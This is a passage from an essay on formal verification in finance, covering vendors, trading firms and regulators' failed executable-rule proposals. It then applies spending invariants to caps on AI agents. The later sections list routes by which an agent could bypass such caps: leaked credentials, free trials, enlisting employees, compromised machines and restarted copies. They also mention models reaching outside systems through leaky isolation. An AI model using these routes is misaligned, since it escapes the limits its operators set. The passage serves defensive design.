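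The venue can check its market data by comparing the quotes it used with a second source and measuring the delay. Engineers can also prove that the program follows a rule for old data, such as suspending pegged orders when the last quote is more than a set number of milliseconds old, although they still have to trust the clock.

Later changes are the most predictable reason for a proof to go out of date. Bullish rechecks its proofs with every code change, which is a good way to handle changes to the software. Rechecking doesn't catch a change in the law or in the venue's published rules, because the old code will still match the old model. Someone has to be responsible for reading each rule change and deciding whether the model needs to change.

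A reviewer who hears that a venue or a risk check is "formally verified" should ask for:

1. The exact statements proved, with every assumption, and an explanation in English from someone who did not write them.
2. The fingerprint of the verified program and of the one on each production server, with the processor type and current settings.
3. A description of how the venue connected the model to the code, including the order types and messages that the connection leaves out.
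4. The results of replaying real logs, with an explanation of every mismatch, and a comparison of those logs with brokers' own records.
5. A list of the checks that run during live trading, and whether each one blocks an order, raises an alarm or only counts.
6. Evidence that the proof fails when engineers put known past faults back into the code.
7. The date of the last complete check, and the name of the person who decides when a change requires a new one.

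## Who uses formal verification in finance and why it has stayed rare

Few trading firms have published enough for an outsider to tell who uses formal verification or why it has stayed rare. The proofs that anyone can rerun are mostly academic. Sarswat and Singh released an early version of their Coq work on auctions in *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019), and Garg and Sarswat later covered continuous trading. Neither pair reports that an exchange has adopted its programs. Bullish is the best-documented case of an operator verifying part of its own platform. Most other reports of verification at real venues come from one vendor, Imandra.

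### Imandra and its clients

Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore, former college roommates, founded the company as Aesthetic Integration. Ignatovich had run the central risk trading desk at Deutsche Bank in London, and Passmore was a mathematician. In an April 2015 white paper, they compared trading algorithms to autopilots and argued that finance should adopt safety methods from aviation and chip design. Four days later they lectured at the SEC's headquarters. In December they won UBS's innovation competition, which had drawn more than 600 applications. The prize was $50,000 and mentoring from UBS, whose filing they had criticized. *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning* (Basar, 2015) reports that the company was by then working with several large financial institutions but does not name them.

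The first named deployment dates from 2017. *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a promotional case study on the website of the OCaml language, describes how Imandra modelled the auction book of SIGMA X MTF, a European trading venue run by Goldman Sachs, and proved properties of its fairness and correctness. Goldman then put the models into production to check trades in real time. *An Introduction to the Imandra Automated Reasoning System* (Passmore, 2019) describes Goldman as "now public" about using the tool on some of its most complex trading algorithms. Both accounts come from Imandra's side. The deployment is probably real, since a small vendor would take a serious risk by falsely naming Goldman for years, but neither account states which properties Imandra proved or what the live checks have found.

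The case study also lists Citi as a user but doesn't name a system. A bank runs thousands of programs, so its name alone is weak evidence of how it uses Imandra's tools. No public source links them to the order-entry system behind Citi's mistaken share sale of 2022.

Imandra made its broadest claim in a press release, Markets Media's *AI Startup Imandra Gains Traction Across European Exchanges* (2024), which said that it "supervises" exchange technology responsible for about 25% of European equities trading. One or two large exchange groups could account for that share, and "supervises" doesn't specify how much of their rulebooks the models cover. In Global Trading's *Imandra’s ‘digital twin’ exchange solution allows firms to test resilience*, the company's strategy chief, Paul Brennan, described the full sequence of modelling, proof, testing and audit, which he said runs daily once it is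 set up. If clients do all of this, it is the most complete use of formal methods in finance. But the interview attributes the 25% figure to Imandra and does not name an exchange or describe a discrepancy. Imandra's website says that the company "can't go into details" about customers.

| User | Reported use | Who has described it publicly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | Verified model of an auction book, checking live trades | Imandra and a promotional case study |
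| Citi | Not specified | The same case study |
| Unnamed European exchanges | Proofs, generated tests and daily audits | Imandra |
| Itiviti, a supplier of trading software | Generated tests for connecting new clients | Imandra, in a release carried by Mondo Visione |
| BLOX Markets | Connection tests and software checks for a planned venue | Both companies |

BLOX Markets, a New York company, is the only venue operator in the table to have described its plans in its own words. In a joint announcement on June 30, 2026, Imandra (2026) and BLOX presented two products that BLOX had chosen for Openpool, a planned US stock-trading venue for retail investors. Openpool was not yet operating, and BLOX still had to file with regulators and obtain approval.

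One of the products, Imandra Connectivity, covers the messages between brokers and the venue. Most brokers use a standard format called FIX, but each venue has its own variations, which it usually describes in a static document. Openpool will instead publish a machine-readable model from which brokers can generate a simulator and tests for their own software. The other product, CodeLogician, helps engineers and AI coding agents build a model of a program and prove properties of it. It could therefore cover Openpool's matching rules, but BLOX does not commit in the announcement to proving price-time priority or any other specific property.

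In 2015 Imandra was marketing proofs that a dark pool was fair. In 2026 it advertised its connectivity product most prominently, describing it as deployed at leading venues in the US, the UK and Europe. According to the OCaml case study, Imandra cut FIX certification from days to hours. A venue earns money sooner if brokers can connect sooner, but a proof of fairness may not bring in any extra orders.

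### Why Jane Street waited

The trading firm Jane Street faced few of the usual obstacles to formal verification, so it is a good test of whether they explain why the practice is rare in finance. It writes most of its software in OCaml, a language well suited to proof, and employs many programmers who enjoy advanced type systems. It could have verified its own code without asking a regulator or publishing anything. Yet Yaron Minsky wrote on the Jane Street blog in June 2026 that he had told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in formal methods.

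Minsky's reason was the amount of work involved. He cited seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. They spent 25 person-years on 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day per line, and wrote about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, a trading system of 100,000 lines would take 50,000 person-days, or more than 200 years of work for one specialist. Minsky thought that much work could make sense for a security-critical program with a fairly clear specification, but not for even Jane Street's most critical software.

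He made an exception for special cases, notably hardware. Chip designers had adopted formal methods after Intel's Pentium division bug of 1994, which cost Intel nearly $500 million, according to Aesthetic Integration's white paper. Circuits also have a fixed number of states, so automatic tools can often check them with less human guidance than a large program needs.

AI coding agents changed Minsky's view of how much work formal verification takes and how much it helps. Agents still need human help with complex proofs, he wrote, but they can do much of the drudgery and handle the details of each proof system, so more programmers can use one. They also produce a lot of code that people have to review, and some of it breaks invariants that the rest of the program relies on. Proofs could reduce the amount of reviewing. Checking them could also show when an agent's latest attempt is wrong, which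 helps the agent improve.

Jane Street had already seen some of this benefit from types, a simple form of formal specification that the compiler checks. Its version of OCaml can rule out all data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. But a risk check with two gateways could have no data races and still allow a position over its limit. To prevent that, a programmer has to specify the limit and prove that the code enforces it, which is the kind of work Jane Street now wants to make routine.

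Jane Street was only starting to interview people for a formal methods team when Minsky wrote, so its case is evidence that the firm changed its mind about formal methods, not that it has verified its trading software. It also has the rare advantage of controlling its programming language, so it can build specifications into it. In the meantime it relies on older safeguards. In *Now more than ever*, a talk on reliable software, Minsky (2026) stressed types, tests that show programmers what a system does, and code review.

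### Cost and constant change

Cost explains the lack of proofs about running code much better than it explains the lack of models. Aesthetic Integration (2015) told the SEC that it had encoded UBS's form in less than a week and that someone who knew an exchange's design could model it in a month. Even if those figures were several times too low, a large bank could easily have afforded a model. At seL4's rate, fully verifying an 800-line program, the size of the UBS model, would take 400 person-days.

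AI agents are now reducing the work of writing proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of the verification language F*, dates the change to late 2025, when agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. Bullish closed its 26 open assumptions in 17 hours, and Chaudhuri and colleagues, who verified Signal's code, describe formal verification as "historically too expensive for most software". People still have to decide what to prove. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, engineers had to translate two English specifications into mathematics by hand before they could check the reactor's protection software. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that the project ran from 1989 to 1993, grew to more than 80 people and cost £7 million for about 100,000 lines of code. In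 its own review, the operator attributed much of the expense to the translation.

Frequent changes add to the cost. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that the firm's auditors can rarely connect a proof to deployed blockchain code within an audit of a few weeks, partly because clients keep changing the code and partly because many have no complete specification. Exchanges have an advantage here because they generally have to file a rule change before they make it, which gives an engineer a text to model and time to rerun the proofs. They can also automate the rechecking, as Bullish does, which is a better response to frequent changes than having no model.

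Keeping people interested may be harder than keeping the proofs up to date. From the early 1980s, IBM and Oxford University wrote formal specifications for parts of CICS, a transaction-processing system that large banks and retailers depended on. Developers found more problems early and fewer late, and the collaboration won a Queen's Award in 1992. When some of those involved met again in 2011, they found little trace of the method at IBM. Jones, who had worked on the project, and his former colleague Steve King thought this was because the project had too few supporters inside the company, some of them moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers took over. Jones's notes from the time also record a fairly senior manager saying that they hated mathematics.

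The same history suggests a weakness in relying on outside vendors. Jones and Thomas conclude from several projects that separating the people who write the mathematics from the people who design the system wastes effort. Aesthetic Integration's model of the UBS pool is an extreme case of this separation, because the company wrote it without the bank's designers.

### Secrecy, fines and the alternative of testing

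Secrecy makes formal verification look rarer than it is. A bank that has verified its risk checks gains little by announcing it, and competitors might learn how its systems work from a list of proved properties. Imandra's unnamed exchanges may be exactly what the company describes. But Jane Street could have used formal methods privately and still decided against them. Secrecy probably does more harm by limiting reuse. Garg and Sarswat published thousands of lines of Coq that others can build on, whereas anything Goldman's engineers learned from verifying an auction book has stayed with Goldman and its vendor.

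Fines give firms little incentive to adopt formal verification. UBS paid a $14.4 million settlement, roughly four hours' income, in a year when it reported operating income of about 30.6 billion Swiss francs. The Hong Kong regulator fined BNP Paribas the equivalent of $1.9 million in 2015, alleging that the bank's dark pool had failed to follow price priority for almost a year and a half.

Suppose a manager was deciding whether to verify a matching engine with 10,000 lines of code, and a specialist cost $300,000 a year. At seL4's rate, verification would take about 23 person-years and cost around $7 million. If the only benefit were avoiding a $14 million fine, the project would break even only if the manager thought the firm had a one-in-two chance of being fined without the proof. At the few dollars per line recently reported for AI-written proofs of cryptographic code, the proof might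 cost $50,000, and a chance of about one in 280 would be enough. Both estimates exclude writing the specification and maintaining the proof, which may now cost more than the proof itself.

Small fines can only partly explain why formal verification is rare, because trading firms also bear their own losses. Knight's loss of over $460 million gave every broker a strong financial reason to prevent a repeat, but the obvious remedies, a working limit on outgoing orders and a check for old code on the servers, are much cheaper than a proof. A firm that lacks these basic controls is right to add them before hiring a specialist in theorem proving.

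Testing is good enough for many of the faults that remain, mainly because many mistakes in finance can be undone. BATS's four-year error cost customers only about $17,000, and NYSE could cancel trades and compensate members after its skipped auctions. Imandra's 2024 release cites a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, as evidence that software causes the vast majority of market outages. The release gives failed software releases and invalid instructions as examples, few of which a proof about matching rules would prevent.

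Testing and repair work least well when an error favors one group of traders over another without anyone noticing. NYSE's members knew within minutes that something had gone wrong, but a trader who lost a place in the queue at Direct Edge probably never found out, and so could not complain or ask for compensation. The venue has little to gain by looking for such faults because it doesn't bear the loss.

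### An electronic purse and smart contracts

Formal methods went further in two areas of finance where mistakes are difficult to reverse. In the 1990s the British bank NatWest developed Mondex, a smart card that held electronic cash. One card could pay another without a central computer approving the transfer. A flaw that let cards create money could therefore have been used for forgery, and the bank might not have noticed until the false money was in circulation. The developers aimed for the highest level in the European security evaluation scheme of the time, E6, which required formal specifications. Susan Stepney, David Cooper and Jim Woodcock published the specification and proof in 2000.

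The main properties are short. Let *T* be the total held on all genuine cards and *U* the total that the cards have recorded as lost in failed transfers. Whatever happens to the messages between cards,

*T* never increases through a transfer, and *T* + *U* stays the same.

Suppose one card pays £5 to another. The paying card deducts the £5 before it sends the value. If someone pulls the card out of the reader between those two steps, the other card receives nothing, *T* falls by £5, and the bank can tell from the cards' records that £5 went missing. If the paying card deducted the money only after the other card had confirmed receipt, pulling the paying card out at the wrong time would leave the £5 on both cards, and *T* would rise. The hard part was proving that the real protocol, with its separate messages and interruptions, always behaved like this simple transfer. The team proved this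 by hand, and in 2006 several research groups redid the proof with software tools.

Mondex had almost all the conditions favoring formal verification that trading venues lack. Its rules were few and could not change once the cards were issued. The bank would have borne the loss from forged money, and an outside evaluator demanded mathematical evidence. Despite the proof, the cards never became popular.

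Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain, are unusually exposed to attack, though they have no equivalent of the E6 requirement. Anyone can usually read a contract's code and send it instructions. An attacker who finds a fault can take the money within seconds, and often no authority can reverse the transfer. Many contracts are also hard to change after release. In 2020 researchers at the company Runtime Verification proved the correctness of the compiled code for the contract that collects deposits from the operators of Ethereum, a large blockchain. They found several critical faults along the way, some caused by bugs in the compiler.

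Blockchain developers can also accept trade-offs that a stock exchange would probably refuse. Klinck and colleagues made their order book somewhat slower so that it would be easier to verify, while exchanges compete for customers who care about millionths of a second. Complete verification is unusual even for blockchain software. Least Authority uses formal methods mainly to find faults for human auditors to examine, and warns that presenting a proof about an abstract model as "high assurance" can create false confidence.

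These contrasts suggest that verification can spread without a legal requirement. A regulator insisted on it at Sizewell B, but Intel and the blockchain developers adopted it because a fault could be very expensive and hard to reverse. Mistakes cost trading venues less, so a legal requirement would matter more for them.

### Rules filed as programs

Aesthetic Integration asked for something close to such a requirement in November 2015, when the trading venue IEX was applying to become an exchange. Writing to the SEC after the comment deadline, the company proposed that IEX encode its rules in a language with exact mathematical meaning, run the resulting model against its trading data every day and report any deviation to the SEC. The SEC would use a formal verification tool to search the design for unlawful behavior. In 2024, Passmore was still asking venues what "strongest possible evidence"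 they could give regulators, but venues have no obligation to provide it.

The letter slightly overstated its aviation precedent. DO-178C, the aviation software standard it cites, specifies how thoroughly tests must exercise the code and accepts formal proof in place of some tests, but doesn't require proof. A similar rule for exchanges would be milder than the company's proposal and would address the letter's fair complaint that financial regulators demand "sufficient testing" without defining it.

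The SEC approved IEX in June 2016 without requiring a formal model. Imandra also lists a comment on the proposal that led to Form ATS-N, which the SEC left in prose too.

Five years before the IEX letter, the SEC had itself proposed executable rules for asset-backed securities. These are bonds that pay investors out of a pool of loans, such as mortgages, in an order called the waterfall. If senior investors are due $600,000 this month and junior investors $300,000, but borrowers pay only $700,000, the senior investors get their full amount and the junior investors get $100,000. The contract also has to specify whether the missing $200,000 carries over to next month and whether it earns interest. Writing the waterfall as a program forces a choice on both points, which a prospectus can leave unclear.

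SEC (2010) proposed that issuers file the waterfall as Python source code along with the prospectus. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Proposes Waterfall Computer Program for ABS issues* explained that investors could then download the program and run it with data about the loans. The program would have supplied the formal model, though not the formal verification itself. An analyst could have used the model to check, for instance, that the payments always add up to the money collected.

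The industry disliked the idea. Asset Securitization Report's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles* found the comments on the waterfall and Python "much shriller" than those on a rule that would have made issuers keep 5% of each deal. The American Securitization Forum (2010), a trade body, sent the SEC a separate letter on the waterfall program alone. Later opposition focused on whether the program was worth its cost. In April 2015 SEC staff met Intex, a company that sells models of these waterfalls and would have faced competition from free ones. The papers from that meeting include Bubb's (2015) *The SEC's Waterfall Software Development Proposal*, which uses the proposal as a case study in the need for better cost-benefit analysis. But Bloomberg (2014) urged the SEC to adopt the requirement, arguing that Python programs would be clear, consistent and widely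 accessible.

The SEC left the program out of its final rules in August 2014. Mondaq's *Regulation AB II* notes that the SEC had said in 2011 it would deal with the requirement separately. After the 2014 rules came out, the trade association SIFMA was still discussing the requirement with SEC staff as one of several "Unfinished Items", but no final rule followed.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) met stronger resistance when it sought access to firms' secret code. Its Regulation Automated Trading, proposed in November 2015, would have required certain algorithmic traders to keep their source code in a repository and give the CFTC or the Justice Department access without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code contained their most valuable trade secrets, that a government copy could leak or attract hackers, and that investigators should have to follow the usual legal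 process. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require either a subpoena or a vote of its commissioners before staff could see the code. Critics, including Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, still objected, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020. The CFTC replaced it with three general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading.

Of the two failed proposals, only the CFTC's would have exposed private information, namely firms' trading strategies. A waterfall is a public promise to investors, so filing it as a program reveals only what the prospectus should already contain. The CFTC also could not have determined from a strategy's source code alone whether the firm's risk checks worked, because staff would have had to study a large program with no exact statement of what it was supposed to do. A formal model of the risk checks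 alone, with evidence that the running code followed it, would have been more useful to the regulator and revealed much less about the strategy.

Most progress on executable rules has come from the industry writing them for its own convenience. Since 2022 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, has published code that expresses its members' shared reading of the rules for reporting derivatives trades, and it has added rules from Europe and Asia. Firms use the code so that they don't each have to interpret the same text alone, but regulators do not treat it as the law. Openpool's machine-readable model is also meant for convenience, since it will help brokers connect. BLOX will still have to describe the venue in prose on the SEC's forms when it makes its regulatory filing.

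## Applying the procedure to resource caps on AI systems

An AI agent carries out tasks using software tools, with little human supervision. A company that gives one a cloud account or a payment card has much the same problem as a broker with an unpredictable customer. The company wants to approve ordinary requests and be certain that the total stays below a limit. The proof of the position limit looks like a useful precedent because it holds whatever the customer tries to buy.

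### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about AI systems that cover far more than spending. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems supply three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
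- A verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Where no proof is available, an upper bound on the probability of a violation may do instead.

A safety specification is the same kind of property as those in the earlier proofs, and a world model is the formal model together with its assumptions about the environment.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone are inadequate because testers can miss failures that determined users later find. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A spending cap belongs at level 3, with other hand-written specifications of limited properties, and engineers can attempt it now.

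The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, is funding a related programme, Safeguarded AI. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the second version, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely and explains that AI progressed faster than expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write models and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the original machine-learning area as cancelled.

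The first applications are in cybersecurity. Awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and the proposal deadline passed on October 31, 2026. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA now mostly funds better ways to verify software and physical systems, so the gatekeeper idea remains untested.

### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the broker's method to an AI system is short:

1. A cap is an inequality over a ledger, such as "total spending is at most $1,000".
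2. Every use of the resource passes through a check that can refuse it.
3. The check is simple code, so engineers can prove that it never approves a request that would break the inequality.
4. The cap therefore holds for every request the AI might make, and nobody has to model the AI.

The same reasoning worked for Nasdaq's learned holding period. It would also hold for a confused AI, a malicious one, or next year's version. The third premise is also the most likely to hold, because a spending check can be a few lines long and Google DeepMind's agents have proved much harder properties of Signal's compiled code.

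The weakness is in inferring real-world outcomes from the behavior of the check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can prove, for example, that the check never approves a request that takes the ledger above $1,000. To prove that the AI never costs the company more than $1,000, it would also need a model of who else can charge the company, when, and for how much.

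### Two machines for a day

Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the AI requests eight-processor machines that rent for $2.50 an hour per processor. One machine costs $20 an hour, or $480 a day. Two one-day rentals cost $960, so both pass the check.

But the cloud company renews each rental automatically until someone cancels it. On day two the machines still cost $40 an hour, so the remaining $40 lasts one hour, and by the end of the day the bill is $1,920. If nobody cancels the rentals for 30 days, it reaches $28,800. The AI made only two requests, and the check handled both as its designers intended.

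The designers chose the wrong property. They should have counted what the company had already agreed to pay, just as the position limit counts open orders. Let *S* be the amount spent, *C* the worst-case remaining cost of everything the company has committed to, and *L* the cap. The correct invariant is

*S* + *C* ≤ *L*.

The proof follows the one for the position limit. The check approves a request with a worst-case cost of *w* only if *S* + *C* + *w* ≤ *L*, and then adds *w* to *C*. Each charge moves the amount charged from *C* to *S*. The check subtracts the rest of a commitment from *C* only when the seller confirms that the commitment has ended.

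With fixed terms, the two rentals bring *C* to $960, and the check rejects a third rental. A rental that renews indefinitely has no finite *w*, so the check must reject it or require an end date.

A company could instead accept renewals and have a program shut the machines down before spending exceeds the cap. If a shutdown takes up to 30 minutes, two machines can cost $20 during that time, so the program has to start the shutdown with at least $20 left under the cap. This arrangement is riskier than an end date because the machines keep running if the program crashes.

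A check that rejects everything also satisfies the invariant. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) addresses this by requiring two bounds on a system's behavior, one on what it may do and one on what it must be able to do. For the rental check, the second bound could require it to approve every request whose stated worst-case cost fits under the cap.

The proof relies on several assumptions about the world outside the check:

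- The worst-case cost includes storage, data transfer and tax, and the price cannot rise during the rental.
- The cloud company ends each rental on time, and its confirmation is final.
- Two requests cannot both use the same remaining room, which is the race that can defeat a broker's check.
- The AI cannot change the ledger, the cap or the check.
- The AI has no other way to spend the company's money.

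### Costs that the ledger misses

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 63 confirmed cases in which an agent overran its budget or used far more than its owner intended. The cases come from 21 software projects for building agents. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days. Khan looked for failures in public bug reports, so the catalog shows that overruns keep happening but not how common they are.

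Language model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and nobody knows how long an answer will be before the model writes it. Programs that add up the cost afterwards can therefore approve one call too many. In one of Khan's experiments, five existing mechanisms exceeded a two-cent cap in all 30 runs. Some of them limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and in another test such limits let spending reach 1,395% of the cap.

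Khan's own program reserves an upper estimate of each call's cost before sending it, and refunds the difference afterwards. This is the *C* in the rental invariant. The program never exceeded the cap in 160 live runs at different randomness settings. The drawback is that the default estimate is four to six times the real cost. If a call costs $1 and the program reserves $5, 50 simultaneous calls tie up $250 of the budget to spend $50.

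The estimate is an upper bound only if the AI company bills for no more output than the caller allowed. This assumption fails for reasoning models, because companies also charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover. Khan excludes these models from the guarantee and recommends using the company's own reasoning limits as the main control. The exclusion is large, since the most capable models now reason before they answer.

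Khan's ledger also relies on the provider's usage reports. Public bug reports describe missing usage figures, and the provider may never send a final count for a response that the user cancels midway. If the provider charges $3 for a cancelled call but reports no usage, the program refunds the reservation and the ledger understates spending by $3. The invariant still holds for the ledger's numbers, so only a comparison with the bill would reveal the error.

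### Routes around the check

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that places a check between agents and their tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced it in March. According to AWS, every action an agent takes through the service's gateway is intercepted and evaluated outside the agent's code. This is a good design because neither persuasion by the agent nor a bug in the agent weakens the check.

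The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gateway. If a developer leaves the cloud account password in a file that the agent can read, the agent can rent a machine directly, and the gateway will have no record of it. Engineers therefore also need evidence that only the check holds credentials that can be used to spend money. This is hard to establish because they must rule out every other route, including those nobody has thought of.

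Isolation can fail even when a developer has planned for it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems because environments meant to be isolated had internet access.

An agent could gain resources at no cost to the company by using a free trial, asking an employee to buy something, or running its work on a computer it has broken into. None of these would violate a cap on the company's spending, but they could violate a cap on the AI's computing. People who propose a cap should therefore specify whose resources it limits.

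A check by the provider is much harder to avoid because, as Khan notes, software on the customer's side cannot bypass a limit that the provider enforces on its own servers. In the rental example, a prepaid account with $1,000 and no credit would have stopped the renewals without the customer having to prove anything. But a provider knows only about its own sales, so a company that uses several providers has to divide the $1,000 among them in advance, as a broker can divide a limit among its gateways.

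### Copies and helpers

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a team of four research agents, two of which kept sending each other requests for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000.

Ye and Tan give each agent a contract with limits on tokens, calls, time and money, and require that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. If an agent with $1,000 gives one helper $600, it can give another at most $400. They found no violations of this rule in their experiments. However, their definitions conflict when an agent's consumption exactly equals its budget. An agent satisfies its contract if its consumption is *at most* the budget, but the contract becomes "violated" when consumption is *at least* the budget. The practical effect is small, but an attempt to prove that no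 contract is both satisfied and violated would fail on this case.

Race conditions are a bigger problem. Khan recreated a fault found in 11 entries of the catalog, in which several helpers draw on one total at the same time. A Python version without a proper lock exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a version with one never did. In Khan's main program, written in Rust, the faulty version does not compile, because the compiler rejects any program that duplicates a budget or spends it twice. Splitting a $1,000 budget into $600 and $400 uses up the original.

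This protection covers only one running program. Suppose an agent keeps its own ledger and has spent $700 of its $1,000. An engineer restarts it from a copy saved when it had spent $100. The restarted agent's ledger shows $900 left, although only $300 remains. The ledger has to be stored where restarting or copying the agent does not affect it, and the cap's definition has to list which accounts, helpers and copies count as one system.

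### Payment mandates

Google's payment protocol for AI agents, AP2, lets people set spending limits that others can verify. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, announced in April that it would draw on AP2 for its own standards for agent purchases (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

Under AP2, a user who will not be present for a purchase first approves an "open mandate", a digitally signed document with constraints such as a list of permitted sellers. The agent then chooses a purchase and signs a "closed mandate" for it. The company that holds the user's card details checks the closed mandate against the constraints before releasing the means of payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires such checks to run in deterministic code, not in a language model, and treats the agent as a potential attacker.

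The signatures prove cryptographically that someone authorized the constraints, but not that total spending stays within a budget, because that depends on earlier payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* rules require that the new amount plus the total of earlier payments not exceed the maximum, but the budget rule does not specify who must keep track of that total. Suppose a mandate with a $1,000 budget allows both a card and a bank account, held at different companies. If each company counts only its own payments, together they could approve $2,000.

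Farigate, a small company that sells a gate for agent payments, records AP2 budget limits as evidence but lists their enforcement as future work. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product that accepts AP2 mandates also enforces their budgets. The current AP2 specification does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it does not yet define how helper agents share a budget.

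### Dollars, cents and thousandths of a cent

AP2 expresses a payment as a whole number of cents, so $279.99 is 27999. The limit on a single payment is also supposed to be a whole number of cents, but the documentation's example is 100.50. The definition of the total budget does not give a unit, and its example is 1000.00.

If a program compares cents directly with that budget, the AI can spend only $10. The opposite mistake is dangerous. If a wallet writes a $1,000 budget as 100000, meaning cents, and the program checking it reads that number as dollars, the AI can spend $100,000. In both cases an engineer could still prove that the recorded total never exceeds the maximum, because the proof ignores units. Citigroup's trader made a similar error by typing the value of a basket into the field for index units.

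The budget unit in Khan's paper is called a micro-cent but defined as $0.00001, which is a thousandth of a cent rather than a millionth. The definition is consistent with the paper's dollar figures, so the name causes no error inside the program. But an engineer who relied on the name when entering a $1,000 cap would set a cap of $1 million.

In the rental example, if the check mistakes $2.50 for the hourly price of a whole machine, it records $60 a day and approves 16 one-day rentals for $960, when they actually cost $7,680. Giving each unit its own type in the program lets the compiler reject any comparison of cents with dollars, but a person still has to read the price list correctly.

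### Policies in Cedar and proofs in Lean

Amazon's gateway uses rules written in a language called Cedar. Cedar evaluates each request based on the requester, the action and the resource, with optional conditions on the context, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock*. The gateway blocks any request that no rule permits, according to AWS News' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026), and an analysis tool uses mathematical reasoning to find conflicting or redundant rules.

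*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes how AWS modelled Cedar's core in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. AWS then tests the working Rust code against the Lean model on the same inputs.

Cedar does not keep a running total of payments, so a rule that blocks large payments can still allow many small ones that together exceed a budget. Citigroup's limit on each stock order had the same gap. To enforce a budget, another program has to keep the ledger and supply the total in the context of each request, and Cedar's proofs do not cover that program.

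AWS's service can translate customers' English rules into Cedar, but it may misread a rule, just as a modeller may misread a dark pool's filing. "The agent may refund up to $500" could mean per refund, per customer or per day. Each reading gives a consistent rule, so a search for conflicts would not reveal a wrong choice.

Rashie proposes running Lean itself to check each order from a trading agent. An AI model would translate the firm's policies into Lean, and no order would go out unless Lean could prove that it complied. Rashie's claim that this directly satisfies the market access rule goes too far, because the rule also requires appropriate thresholds and regular reviews. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its figure of five microseconds per decision comes from AWS's tests of Cedar. A simple cap does not need a new proof for each order, because engineers can prove the check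 correct once for all possible orders and then run it as ordinary code.

One of the paper's sample policies forbids trades "exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". This could limit each trade to 10% of the capital remaining, which would let 20 trades in a row use 88% of the day's capital, or it could limit the day's total to 10%. Lean would perfectly enforce whichever version the policy was translated into. Rashie acknowledges that the translation is the system's main vulnerability, but is mainly concerned with attackers who manipulate the translating model.

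Gopinath used Lean to study teams of agents. Each component has its own invariant and votes on proposed changes, and a parent component checks conditions that involve several of them. Suppose two agents share $1,000 and each proposes to spend $600. Each proposal is acceptable alone, but the parent rejects the pair because together they exceed the shared budget. Gopinath's main theorem shows that if every component and every connection meets its local obligations, the whole system meets its specification. Nobody has yet proved that a real distributed system matches the model.

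*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that limits the total risk of statistical error an AI system may take when it conducts research. The limit is needed because an AI that tests thousands of hypotheses will find some false results by chance. The paper includes a Lean proof that uses exact real numbers and a proof in SPARK, a language for high-assurance software, that uses the rounded numbers computers work with.

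| Work | Proved, or enforced by a compiler | Tested or left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan | A program cannot duplicate a budget or spend it twice. The cap holds in an abstract model under five assumptions | Live runs stayed under the cap. Whether the compiled program always does is an open question |
| Cedar | Properties of the Lean model, such as "forbid" overriding "permit" | AWS tests the Rust code against the model. Customers have to check that each rule means what they intended |
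| Gopinath | Local obligations add up to the overall specification | The match with a real distributed system |
| *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* | The error budget holds in exact and in rounded arithmetic | No machine-checked proof links the two. The experiments used a separate program that matched the verified one in the configurations compared |

### Money, computing, electricity and influence

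| Resource | Possible unit | Who can measure it | What the measurement can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Dollars | Banks and sellers | Renewals, credit and purchases by other people |
| Computing | Tokens or processor-hours | AI and cloud companies | Hidden reasoning, faster processors and machines elsewhere |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | Whoever owns the meter | Machines on other circuits |
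| Influence | None agreed | Nobody directly | Most of what matters |

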